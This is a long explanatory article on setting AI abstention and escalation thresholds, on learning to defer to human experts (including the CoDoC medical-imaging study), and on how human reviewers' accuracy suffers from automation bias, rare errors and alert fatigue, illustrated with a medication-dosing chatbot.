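
1. Collect a calibration set, a sample of cases like those the system will face. Run the finished system on them, record each answer's doubt score and label each answer right or wrong.
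2. Fix a list of *K* candidate thresholds before looking at the labels.
3. For each candidate, count the *n* answers the system would deliver and the number of those that are wrong.
4. Calculate an upper confidence bound, a figure that the true error rate among delivered answers is unlikely to exceed.
5. Choose the loosest threshold whose bound is no higher than the target *α*. If none qualifies, report that the target is unattainable.

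The simplest bound, named after Wassily Hoeffding, adds a margin to the observed error rate:

*observed rate + √(ln(1/γ) / 2n)*

Here *γ* is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The Clopper–Pearson bound instead uses the exact probabilities of getting so few errors in *n* answers, and it is usually tighter when errors are rare. *COIN* (2025), an earlier method, also allows either bound.

Suppose a candidate threshold lets through 500 drafts from the calibration set, 15 of them bad, for an observed error rate of 3 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the Hoeffding bound is about 8.5 percent and the Clopper–Pearson bound about 4.6 percent, so only the Clopper–Pearson bound can certify a 5 percent target. Testing *K* candidates makes it more likely that a bad threshold passes by chance, so the procedure divides the total accepted chance of failure, *δ*, by *K* and uses the result as *γ*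 for each. The theorem then guarantees, with probability at least *1 − δ*, that any threshold the procedure returns keeps the true error rate within the target.

Dong and Shinnou tried this on trivia questions from TriviaQA, with semantic entropy as the score. Qwen2.5-7B got 12.5 percent of the answers wrong when it answered everything. With the Clopper–Pearson bound, it delivered 39 percent of its answers on average at a 5 percent target and 83 percent at a 10 percent target. With the Hoeffding bound, none of 100 random splits of the data produced a threshold that met the 5 percent target.

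A different method, conformal risk control, limits delivered wrong answers as a share of all cases, including those on which the system abstains. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) works through an example with 300 labeled problems and a target of 6.5 percent. The method multiplies 301 by 0.065 and rounds down to 19, then picks the loosest threshold that lets through at most 18 wrong answers. The chance of delivering a wrong answer on a new case is then at most 19/301, or 6.3 percent. But if the system delivered only a fifth of its answers, nearly a third of those could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. A parent who receives a dose from the system needs a limit on the share of delivered answers that are wrong.

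### What breaks the guarantee

Certifying a strict error target requires many labeled answers. Even if every delivered answer in the calibration set is correct, it takes 59 answers to certify a 5 percent error rate at 95 percent confidence, because a system with that error rate would get 58 in a row right slightly more than one time in twenty. A 1 percent target takes 299 answers, all correct, and a 0.1 percent target takes nearly 3,000. Testing several candidate thresholds raises these numbers.

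Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, ran into this limit with small models that choose among fixed options, such as the topic of a news story. Their calibration sets yielded between 60 and 350 answered cases, so certifying an error rate under 5 percent, even at 90 percent confidence, required an observed rate below about 2 to 3 percent. In most runs nothing met that requirement, and the system stayed within the error target only by abstaining on every changed input.

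Searching too freely for a good threshold can also break a guarantee. An earlier method kept a running total as the threshold loosened, adding *1 − α* for each wrong answer it let through and subtracting *α* for each right one. It then chose the loosest threshold at which the total still looked safe. Because the total can rise and then fall again, the method may choose a threshold where the total is low only by chance. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example in which this method exceeds its target. The paper's replacement method first certifies a cautious threshold on separate data, then loosens it only as far as its safety margin allows. This let through more answers than the cautious threshold alone, but the method could certify little when the margin was small.

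Dong and Shinnou took a shortcut of this kind in their experiments, scanning every observed score without dividing *δ* among the candidates. Their theorem doesn't strictly cover this, but the results mostly stayed within the targets. One exception came from Vicuna-7B, a weaker model, on TriviaQA. A 5 percent target could not be certified in 99 of 100 splits, and in the split that passed, 5.7 percent of the delivered answers were wrong. When a target can almost never be certified, an occasional pass may well be due to chance.

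The most serious problem is a change in the inputs. All these guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and future cases come from the same source and could have arrived in any order. If a chatbot that answers dosing questions is calibrated on questions about children's syrup, the guarantee doesn't cover questions about insulin.

Saeed and colleagues certified thresholds for a 10 percent error rate, then tested them on nine kinds of changed input, such as new topics, a different mix of cases or reworded options, with three training runs for each. With a threshold on the probability of the chosen option, the error rate exceeded 10 percent in 15 of the 27 tests for the smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, and in 5 for Qwen3-4B. With a threshold on a score trained on several signs of uncertainty, it did so in 5 and 3 tests respectively. On two of the changed sets, bank customers'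 requests and financial tweets, even the 5 percent of the smaller model's decisions with the highest confidence were wrong 30 to 60 percent of the time, so no usable threshold could have kept its error rate to 10 percent.

Certifying two thresholds, one on ordinary data and one on deliberately different data, and applying the stricter one everywhere reduced the failures to 3 and 2 of 27. It also lowered the larger model's coverage by about seven percentage points. Saeed and colleagues noticed this only after analyzing the results, so it needs a new test. In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2026) found that scores based on likelihood ratios, which compare how probable a case is among right answers and among wrong ones, beat existing methods on changed inputs. A better score reduces the harm from such changes but doesn't restore the guarantee. Restoring it requires new labels from the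 new source, so someone has to notice the change first.

### When bad outputs are rare

Suppose a system produces a million outputs, of which 0.1 percent, or 1,000, are bad. A detector catches 90 percent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the good ones. It flags 900 bad outputs and 9,990 good ones, so its precision is 8.3 percent. Reviewing the flagged outputs at five minutes each takes about 900 hours, or roughly an hour for every bad output caught.

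| Bad outputs caught | Good outputs flagged | False flags | Precision | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 9,990 | 8.3% | 908 |
| 100% | 1% | 9,990 | 9.1% | 916 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 999 | 47.4% | 158 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 100 | 90.0% | 83 |

Cutting false positives to a tenth raises precision almost sixfold, while catching every bad output barely improves it. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about software that detects break-ins on computer networks. In its example, a small site logs a million records a day, about 20 of which belong to real attacks. If a detector caught every attack and wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would still be false. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2 percent of its alarms would be real. Axelsson expected the security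 officer to start ignoring the alarms long before there were too many to check.

Under the cost model above, however, a precision of 8.3 percent is high enough to justify review. Delivering a flagged output would cost 8.3 units on average, and reviewing it about 4.5. Review costs less than delivery whenever precision is above 2.9 percent. This assumes that the reviewer still catches 70 percent of the bad cases after hours of reading good ones, which Axelsson's officer would not do.

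Published test results can be misleading because benchmarks contain far more bad cases than real traffic. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether LLMs can predict unethical behavior, adjusts for this by reporting precision (the share of flags that are right) as if 8 percent of cases were bad. It counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25 percent of bad cases and has a precision of at least 70 percent. A monitor that just met both standards would wrongly flag about 2.8 percent of good cases. If only 0.1 percent of cases were bad, its precision would be 2.6 percent.

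### When reviewers are scarce

A team with 200 hours for that million outputs can review 2,400 of them, not 10,890. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that operators set the threshold according to review capacity rather than a target for precision. Tied scores can leave a team with no usable threshold. If 3 percent of harmless cases receive the highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything flags at least that 3 percent, which is too many for a team that can read only 2 percent.

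One way to account for limited reviewer time in the cost model is to raise *c*, the cost of a review, until the escalated cases fit the available hours. At *c* = 4, the range for escalation narrows to a 5.7 to 20 percent chance of a bad output, and at *c* = 6, to 8.6 to 13.3 percent. As *c* rises, the range narrows toward 10 percent, where delivering and abstaining cost the same and a reviewer's decision is worth most. With the original costs, a review saves 5 units at 10 percent, 2 units at 20 percent, and almost nothing at 3 percent.

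Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, derive a similar rule for yes-or-no decisions. They assume that reviewers make no mistakes, scores are calibrated, and both kinds of error are equally harmful. Under these assumptions, reviewing a case prevents an error with probability *min(p, 1 − p)*, where *p* is the chance that the answer is yes, so the best cases to review are those with *p* closest to 50 percent. As the review team grows, it moves on to clearer cases, and each extra hour of review prevents fewer errors.

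Which cases to send first therefore depends on more than how likely they are to be wrong. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes also ranking cases by how much harm the error would do, how many resources the review would take and whether a reviewer could fix the problem. For example, a pharmacist who can't see the ibuprofen bottle can't confirm which product it is, however likely the draft is to be wrong. In the paper's test, where reviewers could check 20 percent of outputs, this ranking did about as well as ranking by risk alone on one measure of exposure to wrong answers. It did better on another, but that result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error reviewers can fix.

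More review capacity also doesn't help much if the score misses the important errors. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested ways of choosing which answers to financial questions people should review. Reviewing the 20 percent that looked most doubtful from the model's output caught 7 to 25 percent of the confidently wrong answers. Reviewing a random 20 percent would catch about 20 percent of them. Probes that read the model's internal computations caught 26 to 40 percent.

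Capacity also changes from hour to hour. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) reports that in the spring of 2023 Facebook had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer. Platforms typically remove posts that score above one fixed threshold, keep those below a second, lower one and send the rest to reviewers. With fixed thresholds, the queue overflows on busy days and harmful posts stay up while they wait for review, but reviewers sit idle on quiet days when they could be reading posts that the software misjudges.

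Lykouris and Weng replace fixed thresholds with a rule that depends on the queue. For each post, the system estimates the harm from leaving the decision to the software, over the time people are likely to see the post. It escalates the post only if that harm, suitably weighted, exceeds the harm from delaying the review of other posts, estimated from the number of similar posts waiting. In simulations this did substantially better than rules that ignore the queue. They also give some review time to posts the software has little data on, even when those posts aren't the most urgent. Otherwise the software receives human labels only for the kinds of post it escalates and can't correct its mistakes on the rest.

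### When abstaining on doubtful cases doesn't help

Raising the minimum confidence should make the delivered answers more accurate, but it sometimes makes them less accurate. Suppose the dose chatbot's drafts fall into three groups:

| Confidence | Drafts | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 100 | 90 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 100 | 95 |
| Below 0.7 | 100 | 60 |

Delivering every answer gives 82 percent accuracy. Abstaining when confidence is below 0.7 raises accuracy to 92.5 percent, but raising the threshold to 0.9 lowers it to 90 percent and halves the number of answers delivered. This could happen if the model is most confident about a popular misconception. The stricter threshold reduces the number of wrong answers delivered from 15 to 10, but it also withholds 95 right ones, and a parent who gets an answer is more likely to get a wrong one.

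Doku's Confidence Gate Theorem states that accuracy among delivered answers never falls as the minimum confidence rises if, and only if, there are no "inversion zones". An inversion zone is a band of confidence, from *a* up to *b*, in which answers are more accurate on average than those at *b* or above. The proof is that accuracy at *a* or above is a weighted average of accuracy in the band and accuracy above it, so raising the minimum from *a* to *b* lowers accuracy only if the band was the more accurate part.

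Doku concedes that the mathematics is simple and focuses more on why inversions arise. Confidence is usually a good guide when the system's doubt comes from missing data, as with a new customer or a rare diagnosis. It can mislead when the world has changed since the system learned about it, because a case with plenty of data looks safe even if the data are out of date.

Doku tested this on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, with a program that predicts how users will rate films. The program's confidence in a prediction depended on how many ratings it already had for the user or the film. For new users, the typical error fell steadily from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points as the program dropped the least certain quarter of its predictions. When the program learned from early ratings and predicted later ones, the error fell from 1.027 to 1.021 as it dropped the first 10 percent, then rose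 to 1.035 at 25 percent, which was worse than keeping every prediction.

Resetting the thresholds on more recent ratings didn't help, since the scores still ranked the predictions badly. Doku got better results by training five versions of the program and using their disagreement as the measure of doubt. The error fell from 1.024 to 1.001, with one small rise along the way. Using only the age and pace of the ratings also helped, but adding the number of ratings made the results worse again. These differences are small, and the evidence of failure comes mainly from this one dataset.

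Checking for inversions requires only labeled cases sorted into bands by confidence. In an early analysis of advertising data, Doku found that users in the low-confidence band made a purchase or other conversion more often than those in the middle band, 9.3 percent compared with 6.9 percent. A scoring formula with hand-set weights caused the inversion. A standard statistical model trained on the same information ordered the bands correctly.

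## Deciding whether a human would do better than the model

In the cost model above, a reviewer is equally likely to miss any bad output. Real reviewers are better at some cases than others, and a case that is hard for the AI model may be just as hard for them. Researchers call the problem of finding the cases where a human would do better "learning to defer", where "defer" means escalate.

### Comparing two chances of being right

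In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced the idea with the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but does badly on unpigmented cases. A confidence threshold would send all such cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting unpigmented melanoma, the model should answer despite its low confidence. The model should also send the doctor more cases of illnesses the doctor knows well. Madras and colleagues proved that the older approach, which applies a fixed penalty whenever the model declines to answer, is the special case in which the human does equally well on everything.

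Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the ideal rule for a system in which all errors are equally bad. For a case *x*, let *p(x)* be the chance that the model's best answer is right and *h(x)* the chance that the human is right. The system should escalate when

*h(x) ≥ p(x)*

If a review has a cost, the designer subtracts it from *h(x)*.

This rule can flag drafts that a confidence threshold would let through, and the reverse. Suppose the dose chatbot flags drafts with more than a 20 percent chance of being wrong for a pharmacist to review.

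| Question about | Model right | Pharmacist right | Threshold | Deferral rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A brand sold only abroad | 75% | 50% | Escalate | Answer |
| A child with kidney disease | 90% | 99% | Answer | Escalate |
| A drug withdrawn decades ago | 60% | 40% | Escalate | Answer |

With 100 questions of each kind, the threshold produces 180 right answers and 200 reviews, while the deferral rule produces 234 right answers and 100 reviews.

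But the rule only picks whichever of the model and the human is better, and sometimes neither is good enough. A 40 percent chance of a wrong dose is far too high for a child's medicine, so the chatbot should abstain when asked about the withdrawn drug. The designer has to add abstaining as an option.

### Training a model to defer

Nobody knows *h(x)* in advance, so the system has to learn it from records that contain a case, the right answer *y* and the human's answer *m*. One can train one model to answer and another to predict whether the human will be right, then compare their confidence, but this trains the answering model as if it had to handle every case. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population with two groups, where the human judges the larger group perfectly. A simple model trained on everyone may fit neither group well, even though it could have specialized in the smaller one.

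Their method trains both parts together by adding "defer" to the model's list of possible answers. The model divides a total of 1 among all the options, giving each a share *q*. The loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, is

*loss = −log q(y) − [m = y] × log q(defer)*

where the bracket equals 1 if the human was right and 0 if not. The first term pushes up the share of the right answer. The second pushes up the share of "defer", but only on records where the human was right. In use, the system escalates if "defer" has at least as large a share as any answer.

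Minimizing the number of mistakes directly is computationally hard, so researchers train the system to minimize a smoother substitute. A substitute is consistent if minimizing it leads to the same decisions as the ideal rule. Mozannar and Sontag prove that their loss is consistent by showing that, at its minimum, the model's best answer gets a share of *p / (1 + h)* and "defer" gets *h / (1 + h)*. The denominators match, so "defer" gets the larger share exactly when *h* is larger than *p*. For the child with kidney disease, the shares are 0.45 and 0.50, so the system escalates.

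Consistency is a guarantee that assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to learn any pattern. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that this family of losses isn't guaranteed to find an error-free solution, even when a model of the chosen type could achieve one. This weakness showed up in Mozannar and Sontag's own simulations of the two-group problem, where their standard loss only matched training two separate models. A variant that dropped the first term whenever the human was right, which frees the model to specialize, did 6.4 percentage points better.

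The standard loss did better on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who knew five of the classes, it got 70 percent right, and separate models got 62 percent. In a more realistic test, Mozannar and Sontag simulated a typical person from the labels that real people had given the photographs. That person alone was right 95.2 percent of the time, compared with 95.1 percent for separate models plus the person and 96.3 percent for the jointly trained system. But the jointly trained system escalated 48 percent of the images and the separate models only 21 percent, so some of the gain may come from asking the human more often.

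Escalation can also make a system less fair, even when the reviewer is fairer than the model. On a set of tweets, a classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English 23 percentage points more often than other harmless tweets. For a simulated reviewer, the gap was 3 points. When Mozannar and Sontag combined the classifier and reviewer by comparing their confidence, the gap grew to 45 points, and their own method did not significantly reduce it.

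### CoDoC, a test on medical scans

Hospitals usually can't retrain the AI systems they buy. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a Google system that instead adds a separate deferral step to the finished product. *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2023.

For each past case, CoDoC needs the diagnostic AI's score, the clinician's reading and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy, but not the images. From these records it estimates how often the AI and the clinicians were right at each score, smoothing the estimates so that a few odd cases don't distort them. When a new scan gets a score in a range where clinicians did better, typically in the middle of the scale, CoDoC sends it to a clinician. Otherwise it accepts the AI's verdict.

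CoDoC's largest breast cancer test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer. In Britain two people read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC sent some scans through that process and let the AI decide the rest. The share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared rose from 96.1 to 96.9 percent, with no loss in cancer detection, and the number of human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The paper's abstract reports 25 percent fewer false positives, though these rounded percentages imply a drop of about a fifth. In an American dataset, the share correctly cleared rose from 84.5 to 90.9 percent with about half as many readings, but the test included only about 30 cancers, too few to show reliably that detection didn't get worse.

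The tuberculosis results show that deferral doesn't always help. Dvijotham and colleagues tested five commercial AI systems on chest X-rays from Dhaka, Bangladesh. CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of them, while requiring one human reading for every three or four cases. It brought no improvement for the two most accurate systems, which were far better than the radiologists. To check whether a more complex rule could have done better, the researchers let CoDoC train on the test answers and use up to ten separate score ranges. Even then, it barely improved on the AI alone, because the AI's score contained almost no information about which cases a radiologist would judge better.

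Where humans and AI have different strengths, simpler methods can also work. With plenty of training records, CoDoC did about as well as the threshold search used in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, and its smoothing helped only when records were few. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* tested a simple rule on X-rays for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition: the AI passed the cases it was uncertain about to physicians. Accuracy was 80.8 percent for physicians alone, 84.7 percent for the AI alone, and 86.9 percent with the rule. The margins of error overlap, but the result suggests that physicians, though less accurate overall, were better on the cases the AI was uncertain about. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*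 found that strengths differed by stage of liver disease, with radiologists better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model better at diagnosing early scarring.

CoDoC was tested on clinicians' readings from old records, and Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, call the research "purely theoretical" because nobody used the system in a clinic. CoDoC improved on every British reader whose decisions weren't in its training data, which suggests that a hospital wouldn't need a separate version for each radiologist. But radiologists may read scans differently when they know that the AI has had difficulty with every scan in the queue, and old records can't show that effect.

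### The no-free-lunch theorem

Even if the model and the human are both well calibrated, a system that keeps no records and follows whoever is more confident can be less accurate than either alone, as Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. In an invented example, a model and a doctor each estimate the chance that each of 100 patients has a disease.

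| Patients | Model's estimate | Doctor's estimate | Have the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 90% | 90% | 72 |
| 8 | 90% | 40% | 0 |
| 8 | 40% | 90% | 0 |
| 12 | 40% | 40% | 8 |

Suppose a model and a doctor each estimate the chance of disease in the same 100 patients, and both are calibrated. Each gives 80 patients a 90 percent chance, and 72 of them have the disease. Each gives the other 20 a 40 percent chance, and 8 of them have it. If an estimate above 50 percent counts as a diagnosis, each is right about 84 patients. A system that followed whoever was more confident would be right about only 76, because the more confident one is wrong every time they disagree. This pattern would be visible in past records, and a system that followed the less confident one would be right about 92.

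The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no. A rule that is never less accurate than the worst party, in any situation, must always follow the same party, except when another party is completely certain. Being 95 percent sure isn't enough, because a doctor who is right 95 percent of the time overall may be right far less often when the model disagrees. One safe arrangement is to put one party in charge and let the other overrule it only when certain it has made an error.

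This worst-case result rules out a guarantee based on calibration alone, but it doesn't mean that combining human and machine judgment will usually do harm. Peng and colleagues argue that designers need data on how the human's predictions, the model's predictions and the truth relate to one another. Mozannar and Sontag's method and CoDoC both learn from such data.

### What the records leave out

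These records take a lot of work to collect because people have to judge many cases that the model could have handled alone. In the CIFAR-10 test with realistic human labels, Mozannar and Sontag used such labels for only 5,000 images. They trained a program to predict when the person would be wrong and used its predictions for the other 50,000. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, since people's mistakes tend to follow common patterns.

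Even a large set of records may not show why the human did better. A pharmacist can phone the parent to find out which bottle they have, but the chatbot has no record of the call. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that the part of the system that decides who answers must be accurate enough to identify the cases where the human is better and those where the model is. It can't be that accurate when the human relies on information the system can't observe, so some wrong choices are likely to remain however much data the system has.

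A human's extra knowledge also doesn't help if it can't change the decision. Suppose the chatbot abstains whenever a draft has more than a 10 percent chance of being bad. If the pharmacist's opinion could lower that chance from 30 percent to 15 at best, the chatbot would abstain anyway. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) tested this with five radiologists and 500 chest X-rays. When correct positive and negative calls were equally valuable, radiologists' readings that added more information also tended to have more estimated value for the decision. The researchers then changed the payoffs so that a positive call made sense only above an 83 percent chance of disease. Among the tenth of cases where model and radiologist disagreed most, 97 percent now had no estimated benefit from review. Disagreement with the model is therefore a poor reason for review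 unless the human's answer could change the decision.

### Reviewers who tire

The standard method also assumes that a reviewer's skill stays constant. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms at workshops. The share of healthy scans they correctly cleared fell from 82.7 percent in the early morning to 71.7 percent in the late morning. If a model had a 77 percent chance of being right about a healthy scan, the ideal rule would send the scan to an average radiologist in the early morning but not in the late morning.

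Mou and colleagues replace *h(x)* with a chance that varies over time. They estimate it from the case and from whether the reviewer's recent answers were right, using a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running memory of a sequence. The system can therefore adjust when a reviewer gets worse after lunch or recovers after a break, without relying on a fixed schedule. It consistently beat the standard method in tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, but the reviewers were simulated, some of them based on how real people's accuracy had changed.

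In practice, the system can estimate a reviewer's accuracy only from cases that it escalates and that someone later checks. These checks can be slow. A biopsy result, for example, may arrive weeks after a tired reviewer made the decision. Mou and colleagues describe a method by Zhang and colleagues (2026) that instead predicts accuracy from the number of cases a reviewer has already handled. That count is available immediately, but it can't show whether a particular reviewer tires faster than the formula predicts.

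### Several reviewers and correctable mistakes

A system with several reviewers can estimate the expected loss from using each one, including errors and fees, and pick the reviewer with the lowest. The best choice may also depend on what information each reviewer receives. A junior pharmacist with a child's medical record might do better than a senior one without it. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) train a system to choose the reviewer and the information together.

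Their analysis includes an example of an inconsistent loss. One expert has an expected cost of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, while another has an expected cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without the information. But a natural-looking loss, which multiplies a term for the expert by a term for the information, is 0.60 for the first expert and 0.40 for the second. Minimizing this loss selects the wrong expert because it counts the 0.90 option, which nobody would use, and more data would not fix the mistake.

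A reviewer who is often wrong may still be useful if the mistakes are predictable. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather forecaster who tracks daily changes well but always predicts temperatures that are too high. An ordinary deferral system would stop consulting the forecaster. The paper's system learns to subtract the error, and it decides whether to consult an expert by estimating how good the corrected answer could become. This matters early on, when poor corrections make a useful expert look worthless and a system that stopped consulting the expert would never learn better ones. On four test streams, the combined loss from errors and fees was lower than with seven methods that used answers unchanged. The method needs numerical answers and the true outcome after every prediction, so it suits weather forecasting better than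 medicine, where the true outcome may never be known.

### Releasing or reviewing an AI agent's work

Chatrath and colleagues designed READY to measure how much review an AI agent's finished work needs to reach a given level of reliability. Their test uses 750 clinical audits, which are questions about patients' past care. In one, the agent has to decide whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It looks up blood results from before and after the scan, applies the medical definition, and gives a verdict, the supporting evidence and its stated confidence.

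Because the agent finishes its work before the review decision, READY can replay the saved work with many confidence thresholds. It chooses the cheapest threshold that meets the reliability target on one set of cases, then tests that threshold on new cases. The agent qualifies only if the lower confidence bound on the whole arrangement's reliability reaches the target. If people can step in midway, each intervention changes what the agent does next, so those arrangements need new runs or simulations instead of replays.

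Among the 16 agent systems tested, GPT-5.4 got 72.8 percent of the audits right on its own and Sonnet 5 got 72.5 percent. To meet a target of 76 percent, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2 percent of its audits and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6 percent. Choosing GPT-5.4 for its slightly higher score would mean 96 more reviews per 1,000 audits. Accuracy doesn't measure how well an agent's confidence separates good work from bad, which determines how much work people must check.

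READY can use reviewers' measured results or an assumed success rate, and it can report the lowest rate at which an agent would still qualify. But with one assumed rate for all escalated audits, the agent's confidence alone determines which ones are escalated. The system will send clinicians an audit they are likely to get wrong as readily as one they would easily correct. To tell the two apart, a company would need clinicians' verdicts on a sample of these audits, including some that the agent was confident about.

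## How well reviewers handle the cases sent to them

The cost model for setting thresholds described a reviewer with one number, *k*, the share of bad outputs that the reviewer lets through. In practice, *k* depends on whether the reviewer sees the machine's answer, how rare bad cases are, how long the reviewer has been watching and how many earlier flags were false.

### Following wrong advice

Researchers can measure automation bias by giving people wrong advice and checking how much worse they do than without it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) did this with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine American states. The clinicians read case descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease.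 Each cause has its own standard treatment, and a patient may have any combination of the three. Each clinician handled three cases unaided, then six with help from an AI system that scored the likelihood of each cause from 0 to 100.

The main results cover the conditions that the AI nearly always got wrong. Clinicians made the right treatment decision on these 62 percent of the time when working alone and 50 percent of the time when they saw the AI's scores. With the scores, they treated 55 percent of the conditions that didn't need treatment, up from 40 percent, and missed 41 percent of the needed treatments, up from 31 percent. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 among physicians, though the study was too small to compare these groups reliably. Clinicians always did the unaided cases first, so tiredness may account for some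 of the drop.

This matters for escalation because the machine is most likely to be wrong in escalated cases. A pharmacist who opens the ibuprofen case and reads "5 milliliters" at the top starts from a figure the system has flagged as possibly wrong.

### Rare faults and long watches

People also miss things because they have stopped expecting them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (*Nature*, 2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

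In the earlier example of a million outputs, 8.3 percent of the flagged ones were bad, which is close to the one-in-ten condition. Reading a dose differs from searching a picture, so the exact miss rates may not carry over. But if the pattern does, reviewers will become more likely to overlook each remaining error as the model improves and errors become rarer. Reviewers who check a random sample of unflagged outputs have the hardest job, since they may see one bad case in a thousand.

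Attention also fades over time. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported an experiment prompted by the work of wartime radar operators. People watched a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and signaled whenever it made a double step. They missed about 15 percent of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour.

Supervisors of self-driving cars do a similar job. In 2018 a test car killed Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. According to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted its operator only 0.2 seconds before the impact. But the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator had been looking at a phone and that an attentive operator would probably have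 had time to react.

### Alert fatigue

Hospital software warns clinicians about drug interactions and reminds them of overdue tests, and clinicians override many of these alerts. To find out why, Jessica Ancker and colleagues studied three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017). Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder in a visit, so three extra reminders would reduce the likelihood by about two thirds. Acceptance also fell by 10 percent for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. About a quarter of drug alerts and a third of reminders were repeats.

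Clinicians seem to have accepted fewer alerts because of clutter, both within a visit and from repeats, rather than because of workload or familiarity. Those who saw more patients did not accept fewer alerts, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline as clinicians got used to them. The records can't show how many overrides were mistakes. Repeatedly overriding a useless alert is sensible, but the habit could carry over to a useful one. The same worry applies to users who approve a coding agent's commands one after another.

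### False alarms against misses

Reviewers can lose confidence in a flagging system because of false alarms or misses. After false alarms, they learn that a flag usually means nothing, so they respond to flags more slowly and carelessly. If the system misses unacceptable outputs, they learn that unflagged outputs aren't necessarily safe and start checking those too, so the system no longer saves any time.

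Reviewers see false alarms more readily than missed errors. In the table of 1,000 dose drafts, 60 of the 100 flagged drafts were fine, so most of what a pharmacist reads is a false alarm. Only 10 of the 900 unflagged drafts were bad, and the pharmacist never sees those unless somebody samples the unflagged drafts or a parent calls. Reviewers therefore tend to lose trust in the flags long before they learn how many bad drafts went unflagged.

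False alarms may also make people less willing to trust both an alarm's warnings and its silence. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley had 32 students steer a cursor while an automatic alarm monitored a set of gauges. An alarm that missed faults made students less willing to leave the gauges unchecked when it was silent. An alarm that often went off for no reason had the same effect, but it also made students respond less to its warnings and hurt overall performance more. This was one small laboratory study, and a designer would still accept many false alarms to prevent one poisoning, but it suggests that a false flag does more harm than taking up a few minutes of the reviewer's time.

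### Whether to show the reviewer the machine's answer

If wrong advice from an AI model misleads reviewers, a designer could hide the model's advice. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this with 198 people who judged whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. Each person saw 80 photographs that the model had been too unsure to decide. The screen showed only the model's guess for a quarter of the photographs, only the fact that the model had deferred for another quarter, both for another quarter, and neither for the rest.

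| | Model's guess hidden | Model's guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| Told that the model deferred | 61.9% right | about 59% right |
| Not told | 58.4% right | about 56% right |

The two figures on the right are derived from the averages Bondi and colleagues report. People did best when they knew that the model had deferred but did not know its prediction. The researchers suspect that the deferral message made people expect a hard picture and concentrate, but they had no timing data to check this.

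The guess hurt because it swayed people more when it was wrong than when it was right. On photographs the model got right, showing the guess alone raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points. On those it got wrong, the guess lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, to 41.9 percent, worse than a coin toss. People already tended to agree with the model when it was right, so a correct guess could change few answers. They were divided when the model was wrong, so its guess could persuade them to choose the wrong answer.

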